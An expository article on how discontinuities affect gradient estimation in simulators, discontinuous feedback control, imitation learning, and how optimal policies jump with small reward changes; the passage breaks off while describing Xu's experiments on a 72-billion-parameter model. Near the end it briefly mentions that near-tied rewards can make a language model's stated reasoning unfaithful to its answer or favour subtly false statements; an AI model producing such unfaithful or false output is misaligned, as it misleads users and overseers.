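Randomized smoothing makes a discontinuous cost smooth by averaging it over noise. Suppose the cost is 0 when θ + w is negative and 1 otherwise, where θ is the parameter being trained and w is the noise. Without noise, the cost is flat everywhere except at the step. With noise, the expected cost is the probability that θ + w is at least 0, which rises along a smooth S-shaped curve as θ increases.

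Smoothing often makes the problem easier to solve. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) points out that a robot hand not touching an object gets no guidance from a cost that depends only on the object's motion. If noise makes the hand touch the object in some trials, the costs of those trials show which way to move. Noise also averages out small bumps where an optimizer could get stuck, and it penalizes solutions that fail if anything goes slightly wrong.

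### The step function

When θ is exactly at the step and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the true slope of the expected cost is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. But the cost is flat on both sides of the step, so the derivative is zero in every trial. The first-order estimate is therefore zero with zero variance, and more trials do not help. The zeroth-order estimate, with a baseline of zero, has the correct average and a variance of 0.34 per trial, so averaging 100 trials gives about 0.40 ± 0.06.

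The missing part is easy to identify. A small increase in θ moves most trials slightly along the cost curve, and it also pushes a few of them across the jump. If the cost jumps by J at x₀, and p is the probability density of the noise, then

slope of F = average of c′(θ + w) + J·p(x₀ − θ)

The first-order estimate contains only the first term. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of differentiable simulation, states the general condition that averaging sampled derivatives is unbiased only if no such boundary contribution is missing.

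Omitting this term can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the cost falls by 1 for each unit moved to the right, but jumps up by 10 at a cliff edge at zero. With unit noise, the best aim is 1.66 units before the edge. At one unit before the edge, the true slope of the expected cost is −1 + 10 × 0.242 = +1.42, so the policy should move left. But every sampled derivative is −1, so first-order training keeps moving the policy right, past the edge.

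Suh and colleagues observed this in a simulation where a ball must strike a pivoting bar and transfer as much angular momentum as possible. First-order training moved the aim until the ball missed the bar, and never recovered. Zeroth-order training settled on a safer aim. In another task, a policy with 21 parameters moved a paddle for 200 time steps to bounce balls toward a target. The policy trained with the first-order method still missed many balls, although the simulator computed the exact time of each impact.

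### Empirical bias

Many simulators replace jumps with steep but continuous transitions, which makes the first-order estimate correct on average but may not help much in practice. If the step is replaced with a ramp of width 0.01 centered on θ, the derivative is 100 on the ramp and zero elsewhere. A trial lands on the ramp with probability 0.004, so the average derivative is 0.40, the correct value, but the other 99.6% of trials give a derivative of zero.

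In a batch of 100 trials, though, there is about a 67% chance that every trial misses the ramp. The estimate and the measured variance are then both zero, as they are for the true step. There is about a 27% chance that exactly one trial hits the ramp, which gives an estimate of 1.0, or 2.5 times the true value of 0.40. Two hits give 2.0, and no batch of 100 can give an estimate close to the true value.

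Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. With high probability, the samples cluster tightly around a wrong value, even though the average over all possible samples is right. The true variance is about 40 per trial, over a hundred times that of the zeroth-order estimate, but it can't be detected from a batch with no samples on the ramp. Halving the ramp's width doubles this variance. At zero width, the variance disappears and the estimate is permanently biased.

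Stiffness can also cause empirical bias, so the problem remains even if real contact is stiff rather than discontinuous, an objection that came up for learned models of contact. Suh and colleagues give the example of friction, which reverses direction when the sliding velocity changes sign. Simulators smooth this reversal over a small range of velocities, and narrowing the range makes the friction more realistic but worsens the empirical bias.

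### The derivative through an impact

An impact does not always make the cost discontinuous. If the cost depends on a ball's height well after it has bounced, a small change in drop height causes a small change in cost, and there is an ordinary derivative to compute. Getting it right requires the saltation matrix, which earlier gave the gap between two bouncing balls after impact. For any guard and reset that do not change with time, Kong and colleagues define it as

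Ξ = DR + (F⁺ − DR·F⁻)·Dh / (Dh·F⁻)

Here F⁻ and F⁺ are the rates of change of the state just before and after the switch, DR is the matrix of derivatives of the reset, and Dh contains the derivatives of a function h that reaches zero at the guard.

The formula follows from the fact that nearby trajectories switch at different times. Suppose a second trajectory differs from the first by a small gap δ just before the impact. It reaches the guard later by δt = −Dh·δ/(Dh·F⁻), and during that delay it still follows the old dynamics while the first trajectory follows the new ones. After both have switched, the gap is DR·δ + (DR·F⁻ − F⁺)·δt, and substituting δt gives Ξ·δ.

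For a ball hitting the floor at speed v with coefficient of restitution e, the state is (height, velocity) and h is the height. The rule already used for the two balls then follows in a few steps:

- Before the impact, F⁻ = (−v, −g). Afterwards, F⁺ = (ev, −g).
- The reset leaves height alone and multiplies velocity by −e, so DR·F⁻ = (−v, eg).
- The difference F⁺ − DR·F⁻ is ((1 + e)v, −(1 + e)g), and Dh·F⁻ = −v.
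- The top row of Ξ is therefore (−e, 0), and the bottom row is ((1 + e)g/v, −e).

Suppose the goal is for a dropped ball to be as high as possible at a fixed time, set at 0.1 seconds after a ball dropped from 1 m would bounce, with e = 0.8. As before, (1 + e)g/v is about 4 per second. Starting from 1 m, each extra millimetre of drop height changes the ball's height at that time by −0.8 + 0.1 × 4 = −0.4 mm, so the ball should start lower. Differentiating only the reset gives +1 mm, so training would raise the drop height instead.

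Some simulators give gradients with the wrong sign for the continuous motion because they register impacts only at discrete time steps. Suppose a simulator advances in steps of 0.01 seconds and reverses the velocity at the first step on which it detects contact. Changing the drop height by a few millimetres usually leaves the impact on the same step, so the later height changes by exactly the same amount, a slope of +1. Each time the drop height increases by about 4.4 cm, the impact moves to the next step and the later height drops by about 6 cm. The derivative is correct for the program that ran, but the program's output is a sawtooth that trends downward. Shu and colleagues note that the derivative must also include the dependence on impact time to match the continuous motion.

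Grazing contacts are the worst case because the term (1 + e)g/v has v in its denominator. The term is already 177 per second at 0.1 m/s, and it reaches nearly 18,000 at 1 mm/s. Consider a ball thrown upward at speeds that vary randomly around the speed needed to reach a ceiling. Its later position varies continuously with the throwing speed, since a ball that barely touches the ceiling hardly bounces. But the derivative grows without limit as the contact becomes gentler. The sampled derivatives average to the right answer, but their variance is infinite. The saltation matrix fails at the exact grazing point, and also when two contacts occur at once, as when both feet land together. For simultaneous contacts, Kong and colleagues recommend the Bouligand derivative, which combines saltation matrices for the different possible orders of impact.

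First-order estimates can have high variance even without grazing. Suh and colleagues simulated one block pushing another through a spring-like contact. First-order training did better than zeroth-order training with a spring constant of 10, but worse with a constant of 1,000. On a chaotic double pendulum, the first-order variance overtook the zeroth-order variance as the simulated time increased. The zeroth-order variance grows with the number of steps and noise dimensions, but does not depend on how steep the simulator is.

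### Mixing the two estimates

Since each estimate is better in some places, a natural approach is to combine them:

mixed estimate = α × first-order + (1 − α) × zeroth-order

If the samples are independent and the two estimates have variances V₁ and V₀, inverse-variance weighting sets α = V₀/(V₀ + V₁), which minimizes the variance of the combined estimate. This fails on the step function because the measured V₁ is zero, so all the weight goes to the wrong estimate.

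Suh and colleagues also limit the mixture's error. Let B be the distance between the two estimates, ε a bound on the likely error of the zeroth-order one, and γ the largest error the user will accept. The mixture's error is at most ε + αB, so their method reduces α until this bound is no more than γ. If ε alone exceeds γ, the method sets α to zero.

For the step function with 100 trials and γ = 0.2, setting ε to two standard errors makes it about 0.12. The two estimates differ by 0.40, so α can be at most (0.2 − 0.12)/0.40 = 0.2. The mixture is then about 0.32, instead of the zero that the derivatives alone would give. The method works less well with few trials. On a straight line of slope 1, 10 trials give an ε of about 0.9, so the method discards the derivatives even though each one is exact.

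In Suh and colleagues' tests, the mixed estimate avoided the failures of first-order training. It converged slightly faster than the zeroth-order estimate on the paddle task and on a task of moving an object by friction. It performed the same as the first-order estimate on soft pushing.

### The 2026 replication

Onoda and colleagues reran these tests and confirmed that empirical bias exists. In a task that involved throwing a ball past a wall, inverse-variance weighting remained wrong near the collisions even with 1,000 samples per estimate. The safeguard worked there, but its threshold γ needed values from 0.005 to 10⁸ across the tasks. Some of that range is unavoidable because γ is in the units of each task's gradient, but γ still has to be tuned for every new task. With 10 samples in the ball task, the safeguard discarded the first-order estimate everywhere.

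They propose a different test. If costs vary a great deal from trial to trial, then on a smooth function the derivatives must either vary too or have a large average. Their method, called DDCG, accepts inverse-variance weighting only if, allowing for sampling error,

V₁ ≥ 2(1 − c)·(variance of the costs)/σ² − 2·(average derivative)²

where V₁ is now the variance among individual derivatives, and c says how far the function may depart from a quadratic. They used c = 0.3 throughout and found that anything from 0.1 to 0.9 worked about equally well on the optimization tasks.

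On the step function, the costs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so their variance is 0.25 and the right-hand side is 0.35. The left-hand side is zero, so the test fails and the method uses only the zeroth-order estimate. The same happens if every trial misses the ramp. If one of 100 trials hits it, the measured variance rises to 100 and the test passes, but inverse-variance weighting gives the first-order estimate only about 0.3% of the weight.

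DDCG matched or beat the older safeguard on the original tasks. Onoda and colleagues then used three standard simulated robots: CartPole (a pole balanced on a cart), the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper. To make empirical bias more likely, they increased contact stiffness tenfold for Ant and fiftyfold for Hopper. They also introduced IVW-H, which applies inverse-variance weighting separately to each component of the action at each time step, without testing for discontinuities.

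On CartPole, every method except the pure zeroth-order one reached a similar reward. On Ant, IVW-H did best, while the pure first-order and zeroth-order methods both did poorly. On Hopper, the zeroth-order method beat the first-order one, and IVW-H again improved on ordinary inverse-variance weighting. Suh and colleagues' safeguard did not clearly beat inverse-variance weighting on Ant or Hopper for any γ from 10 to a million. Onoda and colleagues argue that some value of γ should have helped if empirical bias had been limiting training. They conclude that variance is the main problem on these tasks.

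The two groups agree that empirical bias occurs and that stiffness raises variance, but they differ over how often empirical bias decides the outcome in practice. The evidence from Ant and Hopper is indirect, since a safeguard that relies on noisy zeroth-order estimates might fail to help even where bias is present. Onoda and colleagues did not report DDCG results on those robots, which would have been a more sensitive test. Walking may also involve fewer discontinuities than the ball tasks, because a ball can miss a bar or a paddle, whereas a foot on level ground always lands on something.

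In a continuous simulator, whether the gradient estimate's error shows up as variance also depends on the number of samples. With a ramp of width 0.01, 100 trials usually all miss it, so both the estimate and its standard error are zero. With 10,000 trials, about 40 hit the ramp, and the estimate is 0.40 ± 0.06.

### Changing the contact model

Another option is to make the simulated contact softer, but a policy may then learn to exploit the softness. In *Bundled Contact Gradients*, Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to run, jump, fight and dance, and tested the policies in MuJoCo. At the softest contact setting, 50, the robot fell in all 20 trials. It fell in 16 at a setting of 100 and in none at 300.

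To train at the stiff setting, they average derivatives around each hard impact. When the contact force exceeds 400 newtons, the simulator makes 10 copies of the robot, displaces the contacting limbs by about a centimetre, runs all the copies for two control steps and continues from their average state. The same first-order method stalled at a low reward without this averaging, but with it reached rewards comparable to PPO's from less than a tenth as many samples. The policies ran on a real G1 robot without further training. These results support the view that gradient variance is the main obstacle to training legged movement.

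Some simulators instead keep hard contact for the motion and use a softened model only to compute derivatives. This can give the optimizer a direction where the true derivative is zero, such as when a hand has not yet touched an object. But Shu and colleagues warn that the result may not be the gradient of the objective being minimized, or of any other objective, so the usual convergence guarantees do not apply.

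Averaging derivatives across samples cannot capture the jump in a step function, because the derivative is zero on both sides of the jump and the average is therefore zero too. Aditya and colleagues keep the contact stiffness finite because their method cannot in general recover the effect of a true jump.

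## Policies that have to jump

In the cases so far, the physics jumped, and the agent had trouble predicting the jump or learning through it. In other tasks the physics is smooth but the right action jumps. An agent may need to go left from one position and right from another a millimetre away, even though its reward and training stay the same. In such a task, a policy that responds continuously to its observations fails from at least some starting points.

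### The dog, the cat and the obstacle

Sontag (1999), in *Stability and Stabilization*, illustrates this with a dog that has to get round an obstacle to reach a cat that stays still. Somewhere behind the obstacle, the dog has to change from going round the left side to going round the right. More precisely, these four statements cannot all be true:

1. The dog's velocity depends only on its current position.
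2. The rule that gives the velocity is continuous, and smooth enough to determine a single path from each start.
3. The dog reaches the cat from every start, and stays near the cat if it starts near it.
4. The ground has a hole in it, the obstacle, which the dog cannot enter.

To see why, imagine a closed ring of dogs around the obstacle, all following the same rule. The rule is continuous, so neighboring dogs stay close together and the ring never breaks. By the third statement, the whole ring eventually gathers in a small open patch around the cat, where it can shrink to a point. But a ring around an obstacle cannot get there without breaking or crossing the obstacle. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a similar loop argument for agents that must respect safety constraints.

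Sontag cites a more general theorem by John Milnor. If a smooth rule brings a system to a stable resting point, the set of starting points from which it does so must be a smooth deformation of ordinary Euclidean space, which rules out a plane with a hole in it.

A continuous rule can still work from almost every starting point, so how much it hurts performance in practice depends on the task. Suppose a point moves around a circle at up to 1 radian per second, toward a target at angle 0. Setting its angular velocity to minus the sine of its angle works from every start except the point exactly opposite the target, where the velocity is zero. From a start 0.001 radians away from that point, it takes 7.6 seconds to get halfway to the target, compared with 1.6 seconds at full speed.

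A vehicle that cannot wait is worse off, because continuous steering will make it crash from some starting positions. Suppose a car drives at 1 m/s toward an obstacle that is 2 m away and 1 m wide, and can move sideways at up to 1 m/s. Its steering changes steadily from full left to full right across the obstacle's width, so its sideways speed changes by 2 m/s per metre of sideways position. The gap between two cars that start side by side then grows by a factor of at most e⁴, or about 55, before they reach the obstacle. Cars that just pass it on opposite sides end up 1 m apart, so they must have started at least 1.8 cm apart. Every car that starts between them crashes. Steeper steering narrows this strip of starting positions, but only a jump in the steering removes it.

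### Forced jumps without an obstacle

A policy may have to jump even if nothing is in the way. Sontag's main example is a shopping cart that can roll and turn but cannot slide sideways. If u₁ is the rolling speed, u₂ the turning speed and θ the heading, the cart moves according to

dx₁/dt = u₁ cos θ, dx₂/dt = u₁ sin θ, dθ/dt = u₂

The cart can reach any position and heading by a series of maneuvers. But if it stands directly to one side of its target, it has to start by turning either clockwise or counterclockwise, and the policy has to switch from one direction to the other at some starting state.

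Roger Brockett proved that if a continuous rule can bring a system to a target and keep it there, then states and actions near the target must be able to produce every sufficiently small velocity. The cart fails this condition because it can't move purely sideways. When its heading is close to 0, a velocity with no x₁ component requires u₁ = 0, which also makes the x₂ component zero.

Some systems pass Brockett's test and still need a control that jumps. Sontag describes one that can move only along circles that all touch at the target, with the horizontal axis as a limiting case. The control must be negative on the right half of the axis and positive on the left half. Along any path from one half to the other that avoids the target, a continuous control must be zero somewhere, and a system at that point would stay there forever.

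Another option is to give up the first statement in the dog argument and let the rule also depend on the time. Such a rule can be continuous and still work for the cart. Sontag cites a general result of this kind by Jean-Michel Coron for systems that stay still when their controls are zero.

### Averaging across alternatives

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of an expert. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the expert's action from each observation. Suppose that half of the demonstrations in front of an obstacle steer left, at −1, and half steer right, at +1. A policy that outputs a has an average squared error of

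½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

The minimum error is 1, at a = 0, which drives straight into the obstacle. Always steering right is safe but has an error of 2. As with the noisy measurements of bouncing balls, neither a more flexible network nor more demonstrations with the same split would help.

Changing the error measure helps only partly. When the demonstrations are split evenly between −1 and +1, every action in that range has the same average absolute error. If 60% of the demonstrations go right, absolute error is lowest at +1, while squared error is lowest at 0.2.

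Averaging conflicting demonstrations can do more damage than a continuous network's blur at a clean jump. In the car example, the blur caused crashes from a strip 1.8 cm wide. If the demonstrators disagree over a strip half a metre wide, averaging can make the policy drive straight ahead from anywhere in it.

### Implicit and diffusion policies

An implicit policy avoids averaging by scoring actions instead of predicting one directly. A network assigns a number, called an energy, to each observation-action pair, and the policy picks the action with the lowest energy. For example, let y be the car's distance in meters to the right of the obstacle's center line, and let the energy be (a² − 1)² − ya. This function is smooth, and at y = 0 it has two equally low points, at a = −1 and a = +1. Moving the car from 1 cm left of the line to 1 cm right changes the energy of either action by only 0.02,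 but the best action jumps from about −1 to about +1.

In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) proved that implicit policies can represent a very broad class of jumps, including cases with several right answers. They then compared these policies with networks trained on squared error to output the action directly. In one simulated task, a particle had to visit one goal and then switch abruptly to a second. There was always exactly one right action, so the task tested how well the policies handled the jump without the separate problem of averaging several right actions. With 2,000 demonstrations, implicit policies succeeded 95% of the time in spaces of up to 16 dimensions, while direct policies reached that rate only in spaces of up to 8.

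On a real robot arm, the implicit policy scored 83% at pushing a block into a slot with 1 mm of tolerance, and the direct policy scored 7%, with a partial insertion counted as half a success. The implicit policy also did better on three other pushing tasks. But implicit policies need more computation and are hard to train well. *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (Ta, Cousineau and colleagues, 2022) warns that some training methods borrowed from other energy-based models generalize poorly to implicit policies.

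Diffusion policies and the related flow policies have since become more common in robotics. They start from random noise and turn it into an action in several small steps. To train a flow policy, engineers mix a demonstrated action with noise and teach the network the direction from the noise to the action. If the demonstrated actions are split evenly between −1 and +1, a perfectly trained flow policy turns negative noise into −1 and positive noise into +1. Each car then goes to one side, although the probability of each side can vary smoothly with the car's position.

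A policy that chooses a side again at every step may undo its earlier choices. If each of 20 steps moves the car 5 cm sideways, choosing the same side every time moves it 1 m, but 20 independent random choices typically move it only about 22 cm. Many robot policies therefore output action chunks, which are short sequences of actions that the robot carries out before the policy chooses again.

The ability to represent alternatives may nevertheless contribute little to the success of these policies. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared flow policies with direct regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. Regression did about as well on most benchmarks and fell behind only on a few tasks that required high precision.

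The flow policies also showed little sign of having learned separate alternatives. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go round either side of it. Even at the line of symmetry, the sampled actions formed a single cluster. Replacing the sampled action with the average of 64 samples reduced the success rate only from 97% to 95%. In a harder task, hanging a tool on a frame, averaging reduced the success rate from 80% to 76%. It would have lowered the success rate far more if the samples had been split between left and right.

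Pan and colleagues explain that camera images and robot states have so many dimensions that two demonstrations rarely show different actions for nearly the same observation. Regression and flow policies can therefore both learn a steep but continuous switch between actions. Pan and colleagues measured slightly steeper switches in the regression policies than in the flow policies.

They attribute the advantage on precise tasks to the combination of training with noise and refining in several steps. To test this, they built a deterministic policy that makes a first guess by regression and refines it once, and it performed about as well as flow. In principle, such a policy should still fail on an even split, because its first guess would be 0 and, by symmetry, so would its refinement. Its success suggests that these benchmarks contain few true splits. Larger datasets, in which many people demonstrate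 the same situation, could contain more. *MARS Policy* (2026) adds randomness only where it matters, because the need for alternatives varies within a task.

### Dithering and hysteresis

A policy that jumps is sensitive to measurement errors near the switching surface, the boundary where its action changes. If a car steering around an obstacle is slightly left of the boundary but its sensor places it on the right, it steers right, back toward the boundary. Repeated errors can make it go back and forth between the two sides without getting past the obstacle.

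de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, showed this in two simulated tasks. One policy, trained with PPO, moved a point around a circle. The other steered a car past an obstacle and came from a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each available action and picks the highest. With measurement noise of magnitude 0.1, the point stayed stuck near the position opposite its target, and a car that started on the center line hit the obstacle. Cars that started 0.15 to either side got past.

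Noise does more damage when the errors persist. Suppose the errors are independent and equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. A car 0.02 to the right of the boundary then gets a reading on the wrong side 40% of the time, so its average sideways speed is 20% of the maximum. On average, the noise turns the jump back into a ramp, much as it smoothed the cost function in training. Independent errors mainly delay the car's sideways movement, which matters most when it is close to the obstacle. But errors that keep putting the reading on the wrong side can hold the car at the boundary, even if they are tiny.

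Hysteresis, which keeps a thermostat from constantly turning the heater on and off, also works here. de Priester and colleagues build it into a policy as follows:

1. Train an ordinary policy and find the boundary where neighboring starts lead in opposite directions.
2. Divide the states into two regions there, and extend each region a little way across the boundary so that they overlap.
3. Train a separate policy on each region.
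4. Keep using one policy until a measurement falls outside its region, then switch to the other.

With the same noise, the new policies reached the target on the circle and passed the obstacle from the starting points where the old policies had failed.

De Priester and colleagues require the overlap to be wider than the noise magnitude, but noise alone can still switch the policy back and forth. If the error can be 0.1 in either direction, readings of a motionless car can vary by 0.2, so only an overlap wider than 0.2 guarantees that this won't happen.

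The overlap also has a maximum width, because both policies must be able to clear the obstacle from anywhere inside it. In the earlier example, a car 0.6 m from the obstacle can still pass on either side only if it is within 0.1 m of the center line. If the sensor error is much larger than 0.1 m, the car has to decide earlier.

With hysteresis, the current observation also no longer determines the action, because the controller has to remember which policy is in use. Two cars in the same place may go different ways, and some take a longer route. On the circle, starting at 0.9π can mean going the long way round, which is 22% farther. An engineer also has to find the boundary first, which is easier for a point on a circle than for a robot that acts on camera images. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) avoids this search by designing the regions mathematically. Its controller switches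 with hysteresis between approaching the target and avoiding the obstacle, and is guaranteed to reach the target safely.

Sontag describes a related remedy, which is to hold each chosen direction for a minimum time before measuring again. The hold must be long enough to move the system clear of the boundary even if the first choice was wrong, but short enough to keep the motion stable overall. Measurement errors still matter near the target, so the system reaches only a neighborhood of the target.

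Some discontinuous rules don't need such a remedy. Sontag reports that a rule can tolerate small errors, even with arbitrarily frequent measurements, exactly when the task has a smooth measure of progress that some action can always improve. The circle has no such measure. For example, distance to the target along the circle isn't smooth, because it has a sharp peak at the point opposite the target.

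### Exponential error in a smooth problem

Imitation can also fail badly on tasks that don't require jumps. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study tasks in which the physics and the expert are both smooth and deterministic. The system is stable with or without the expert in control, so the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially over time. The learner sees n demonstrations of H steps each, but does not know the physics and cannot practice.

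They call an imitator simple if its average action is a smooth function of the state and any randomness it adds has the same distribution in every state. Let L limit the slope of that average action, and M its curvature. Their main theorem constructs a family of tasks with two properties:

- Some simple imitators have an error of at most C₁εₙ on the states in the demonstrations, where εₙ shrinks as n grows.
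- For any method that produces simple imitators, some task in the family gives an expected error in execution of at least C₂ × min(1.05ᴴ·εₙ, 1/(ML²)).

C₁ and C₂ do not depend on n or H. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 131 for 100 steps and more than 17,000 for 200, although the second term in the minimum caps the bound. The theorem covers every method whose only training data are the demonstrations, including methods that are also given the reward.

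The proof relies on two systems that look the same in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Both have two state variables, and the demonstrations reveal how the expert acts only along the second. For a small positive number μ, the first variable follows

- System 1: new x₁ = (1 + μ)x₁ + 1.5μx₂ + u₁
- System 2: new x₁ = −(1 − μ/4)x₁ + 1.5μx₂ + u₁

In system 1, an error in x₁ would grow on its own, but the error also changes x₂, which pushes x₁ back, so the system is stable without control. In both systems, the expert's action includes the term −1.5μx₂, which cancels the influence of x₂ on x₁. An imitator that copies this term removes the push that kept system 1 stable, so it has to add its own correction, a·x₁.

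Each step then multiplies an error in x₁ by 1 + μ + a in system 1, and by a − 1 + μ/4 in system 2. These two numbers differ by 2 + 3μ/4, so at least one of them has a size of 1 + 3μ/8 or more. Errors therefore grow exponentially in at least one of the systems, whatever value of a the imitator uses. The expert for each system applies the right correction, but using system 1's correction in system 2 more than doubles the error at every step and flips its sign.

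The full proof adds a separate region where the expert follows a complicated function that the learner cannot copy exactly. The resulting small error pushes x₁ away from zero, to values the demonstrations never reached after the first step. Smoothness matters because it makes the imitator behave almost like a linear rule near zero, with a single value of a.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on a version of system 1, using 8,192 demonstrations and up to 32 steps of execution. They measured how far the system drifted along x₁, which should have stayed at zero. With behavior cloning, the drift grew rapidly with the number of steps. It also increased during training, even as the error on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion policies drifted less. Action chunks of four or eight steps reduced the drift further and avoided exponential growth. The researchers attribute the effect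 of chunking to the system's own stability, which damps errors while a chunk runs without feedback.

Taking random actions or no action led to less drift over time than any of the learned policies did. This shows that the errors grow because of feedback between the imitator and the physics, since the physics alone would have damped them.

### Jumps as a remedy, and the role of data

A jump in the policy can even prevent this exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler system, in which the next state is either ρx + u or −ρx + u. The learner knows that ρ is greater than 1 but not which sign applies. A smooth policy fails for one of the signs, but several other policies work:

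- A policy can alternate between u = −ρx and u = ρx. One of the two sends the state exactly to zero, whichever sign applies.
- It can choose between them at random. The chance that the state is still not zero then halves with every step, although in the unlucky cases the error grows quickly.
- It can divide the line into bands around zero and use opposite corrections in neighboring bands. The state reaches zero within a few steps, but the policy jumps more and more often as it approaches zero.
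- It can work out the sign from the previous step and apply the right correction.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the physics is unstable without control, some tasks with enough dimensions produce exponential error for every possible policy, including those that jump, randomize or use memory.

So a failure in execution does not by itself show that a policy met a discontinuity. The first premise of the smooth generalization argument fails here, because the agent reaches states that no demonstration covers. The second premise still holds, because the right actions in nearby states are similar.

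Better data can repair the first premise. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behavior cloning succeeds under four conditions: the expert's states are spread smoothly in every direction around its usual path, the expert corrects disturbances, both expert and imitator are smooth, and the imitator is already accurate on the demonstrations. The imitator's execution error then grows at most in proportion to H, even if the physics is unstable without control.

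One way to get such data is to add noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the demonstrations include small mistakes and recoveries from them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that this can remove the need to ask the expert for corrections during training. It would not prevent averaging, though, because demonstrators who disagree about which side to take can still disagree in the new states.

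## Small changes in reward or capability that flip behavior

A driving policy is discontinuous if it steers left from one position and right from the one next to it. A small change in the reward or the agent's capability can also cause training to produce a very different policy, even if each policy is smooth.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyzes the reward-policy map, which assigns each reward function an optimal policy. Xu is mainly interested in language models, but the mathematics applies to reinforcement learning in general.

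### Smooth values and ties between actions

A reinforcement learning agent collects rewards over time. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards.

If a designer changes every reward by at most δ, the value of any fixed plan changes by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The agent may switch to another plan in response, but the best achievable value also changes by no more than this, because no plan's value changed by more. Optimal values therefore have a Lipschitz constant of 1/(1 − γ) with respect to the reward. With γ = 0.99, changing rewards by at most 0.001 changes no value by more than 0.1.

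The best action has no such constant. Xu proves this by working backwards from a reward function under which two actions, a₁ and a₂, tie for best:

1. Raise the value of a₂ by a small amount ε, and leave the other tied actions alone.
2. Solve for the rewards that would produce these new values. They differ from the original rewards by at most (1 + γ)ε.
3. Under the new rewards, a₂ is the only best action, however small ε is. A policy that chose a₁ has to switch.

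Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't remove the jump. If ten actions tie, a policy that picks each with equal probability has to move 90% of its probability to a₂.

If no state has a tie for the best action, a small enough change in reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Changing each reward by at most δ changes each action's value by at most δ/(1 − γ), so an action whose value is Δ below the best can't overtake it until some reward changes by at least Δ(1 − γ)/2. This threshold can be tiny, such as 0.00005 when γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01.

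*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) describes the usual pattern as "piece-wise continuous with sparse discontinuities". In its simplest example, the reward is c times the agent's horizontal position. The agent should go right when c is positive and left when c is negative, so the correct direction changes only at c = 0.

Ties are probably much more common in language models. Xu points out that a reward for the correct final answer gives the same score to every response that reaches it, whatever its length, format or reasoning. A small extra reward can break the tie. In one case Xu discusses, Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck gave a model 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 0.0003 for every token (a word or part of a word) by which its reasoning missed a requested length. Two correct answers that missed by 100 and 200 tokens differed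 by 0.03 points, yet the model learned to control the length of its reasoning and remained accurate.

When two actions earn nearly the same reward, switching between them can still greatly affect things the reward omits, such as whether a model's stated reasoning led to its answer.

### A two-action example

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between action A, worth 1.00, and action B, worth 0.99. A greedy policy, which always takes the more valuable action, chooses A. If the designer adds 0.02 to the reward for B, the policy switches to B every time.

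Entropy regularization makes the switch gradual. It adds a bonus to the reward equal to a temperature α times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions. The best policy is then a softmax, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(value/α).

| Policy | Probability of B before | Probability of B after |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |
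| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.01 | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.001 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

The softmax policy changes continuously with reward because it depends on the size of the gap between the values, while the greedy policy depends only on the gap's sign. Xu proves that a reward change of at most δ shifts at most δ/(2α(1 − γ)) of the probability in any state. In the example, adding 0.02 to B has the same effect as raising B by 0.01 and lowering A by 0.01, so δ = 0.01. With γ = 0 and a temperature of α = 0.1, the limit is 5 percentage points, and the actual shift is just below it.

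At a temperature of 0.001, the policy is still continuous, but a tiny change in reward can change its behavior sharply. Long horizons also weaken the guarantee. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the bound on how much the policy can change for a given change in reward is a hundred times larger than for a single choice.

At a high temperature, the agent often takes inferior actions. In the original example, choosing B 47.5% of the time lowers the average value by only 0.005. But if one action is worth 1.00 and a thousand others are worth 0.80 each, a policy with a temperature of 0.1 picks the best action only 0.7% of the time. At 0.01 it nearly always picks the best action, but the limit on its sensitivity is ten times looser. Xu warns that the extra randomness can blur a model's answers and can make subtly false statements more likely if the reward model scores them almost as highly as true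 ones.

### Staying close to the original model

Developers of language models often use a different penalty, on the KL divergence between the trained model and the model they started from. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) sets out, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

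original probability × exp(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Entropy regularization is the special case in which the original model treats all responses alike.

When two responses earn exactly equal rewards, the KL penalty preserves the original model's preference between them. If the original model preferred one by 100 to 1, the trained model keeps that ratio. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with equal rewards and weak penalties, both common in practice, the optimal policy itself tends to concentrate its probability on few responses.

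A weak penalty also makes the model very sensitive to small differences in reward. With β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. If the original model gave a response once in 10,000 attempts, and every alternative earned 0.01 less reward, the trained model would give that response 69% of the time. Xu's experiments used a coefficient of 0.001, but the training also rescaled rewards, so this is only a rough comparison.

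### Xu's perturbation experiments

Xu trained versions of a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The prompts fell into three classes (safety, human values and general tasks), and each class had its own reward model. Model-1 was the baseline. For Model-2, Xu made a slight change to the safety reward model only. For Model-3, Xu kept Model-1's reward models but removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

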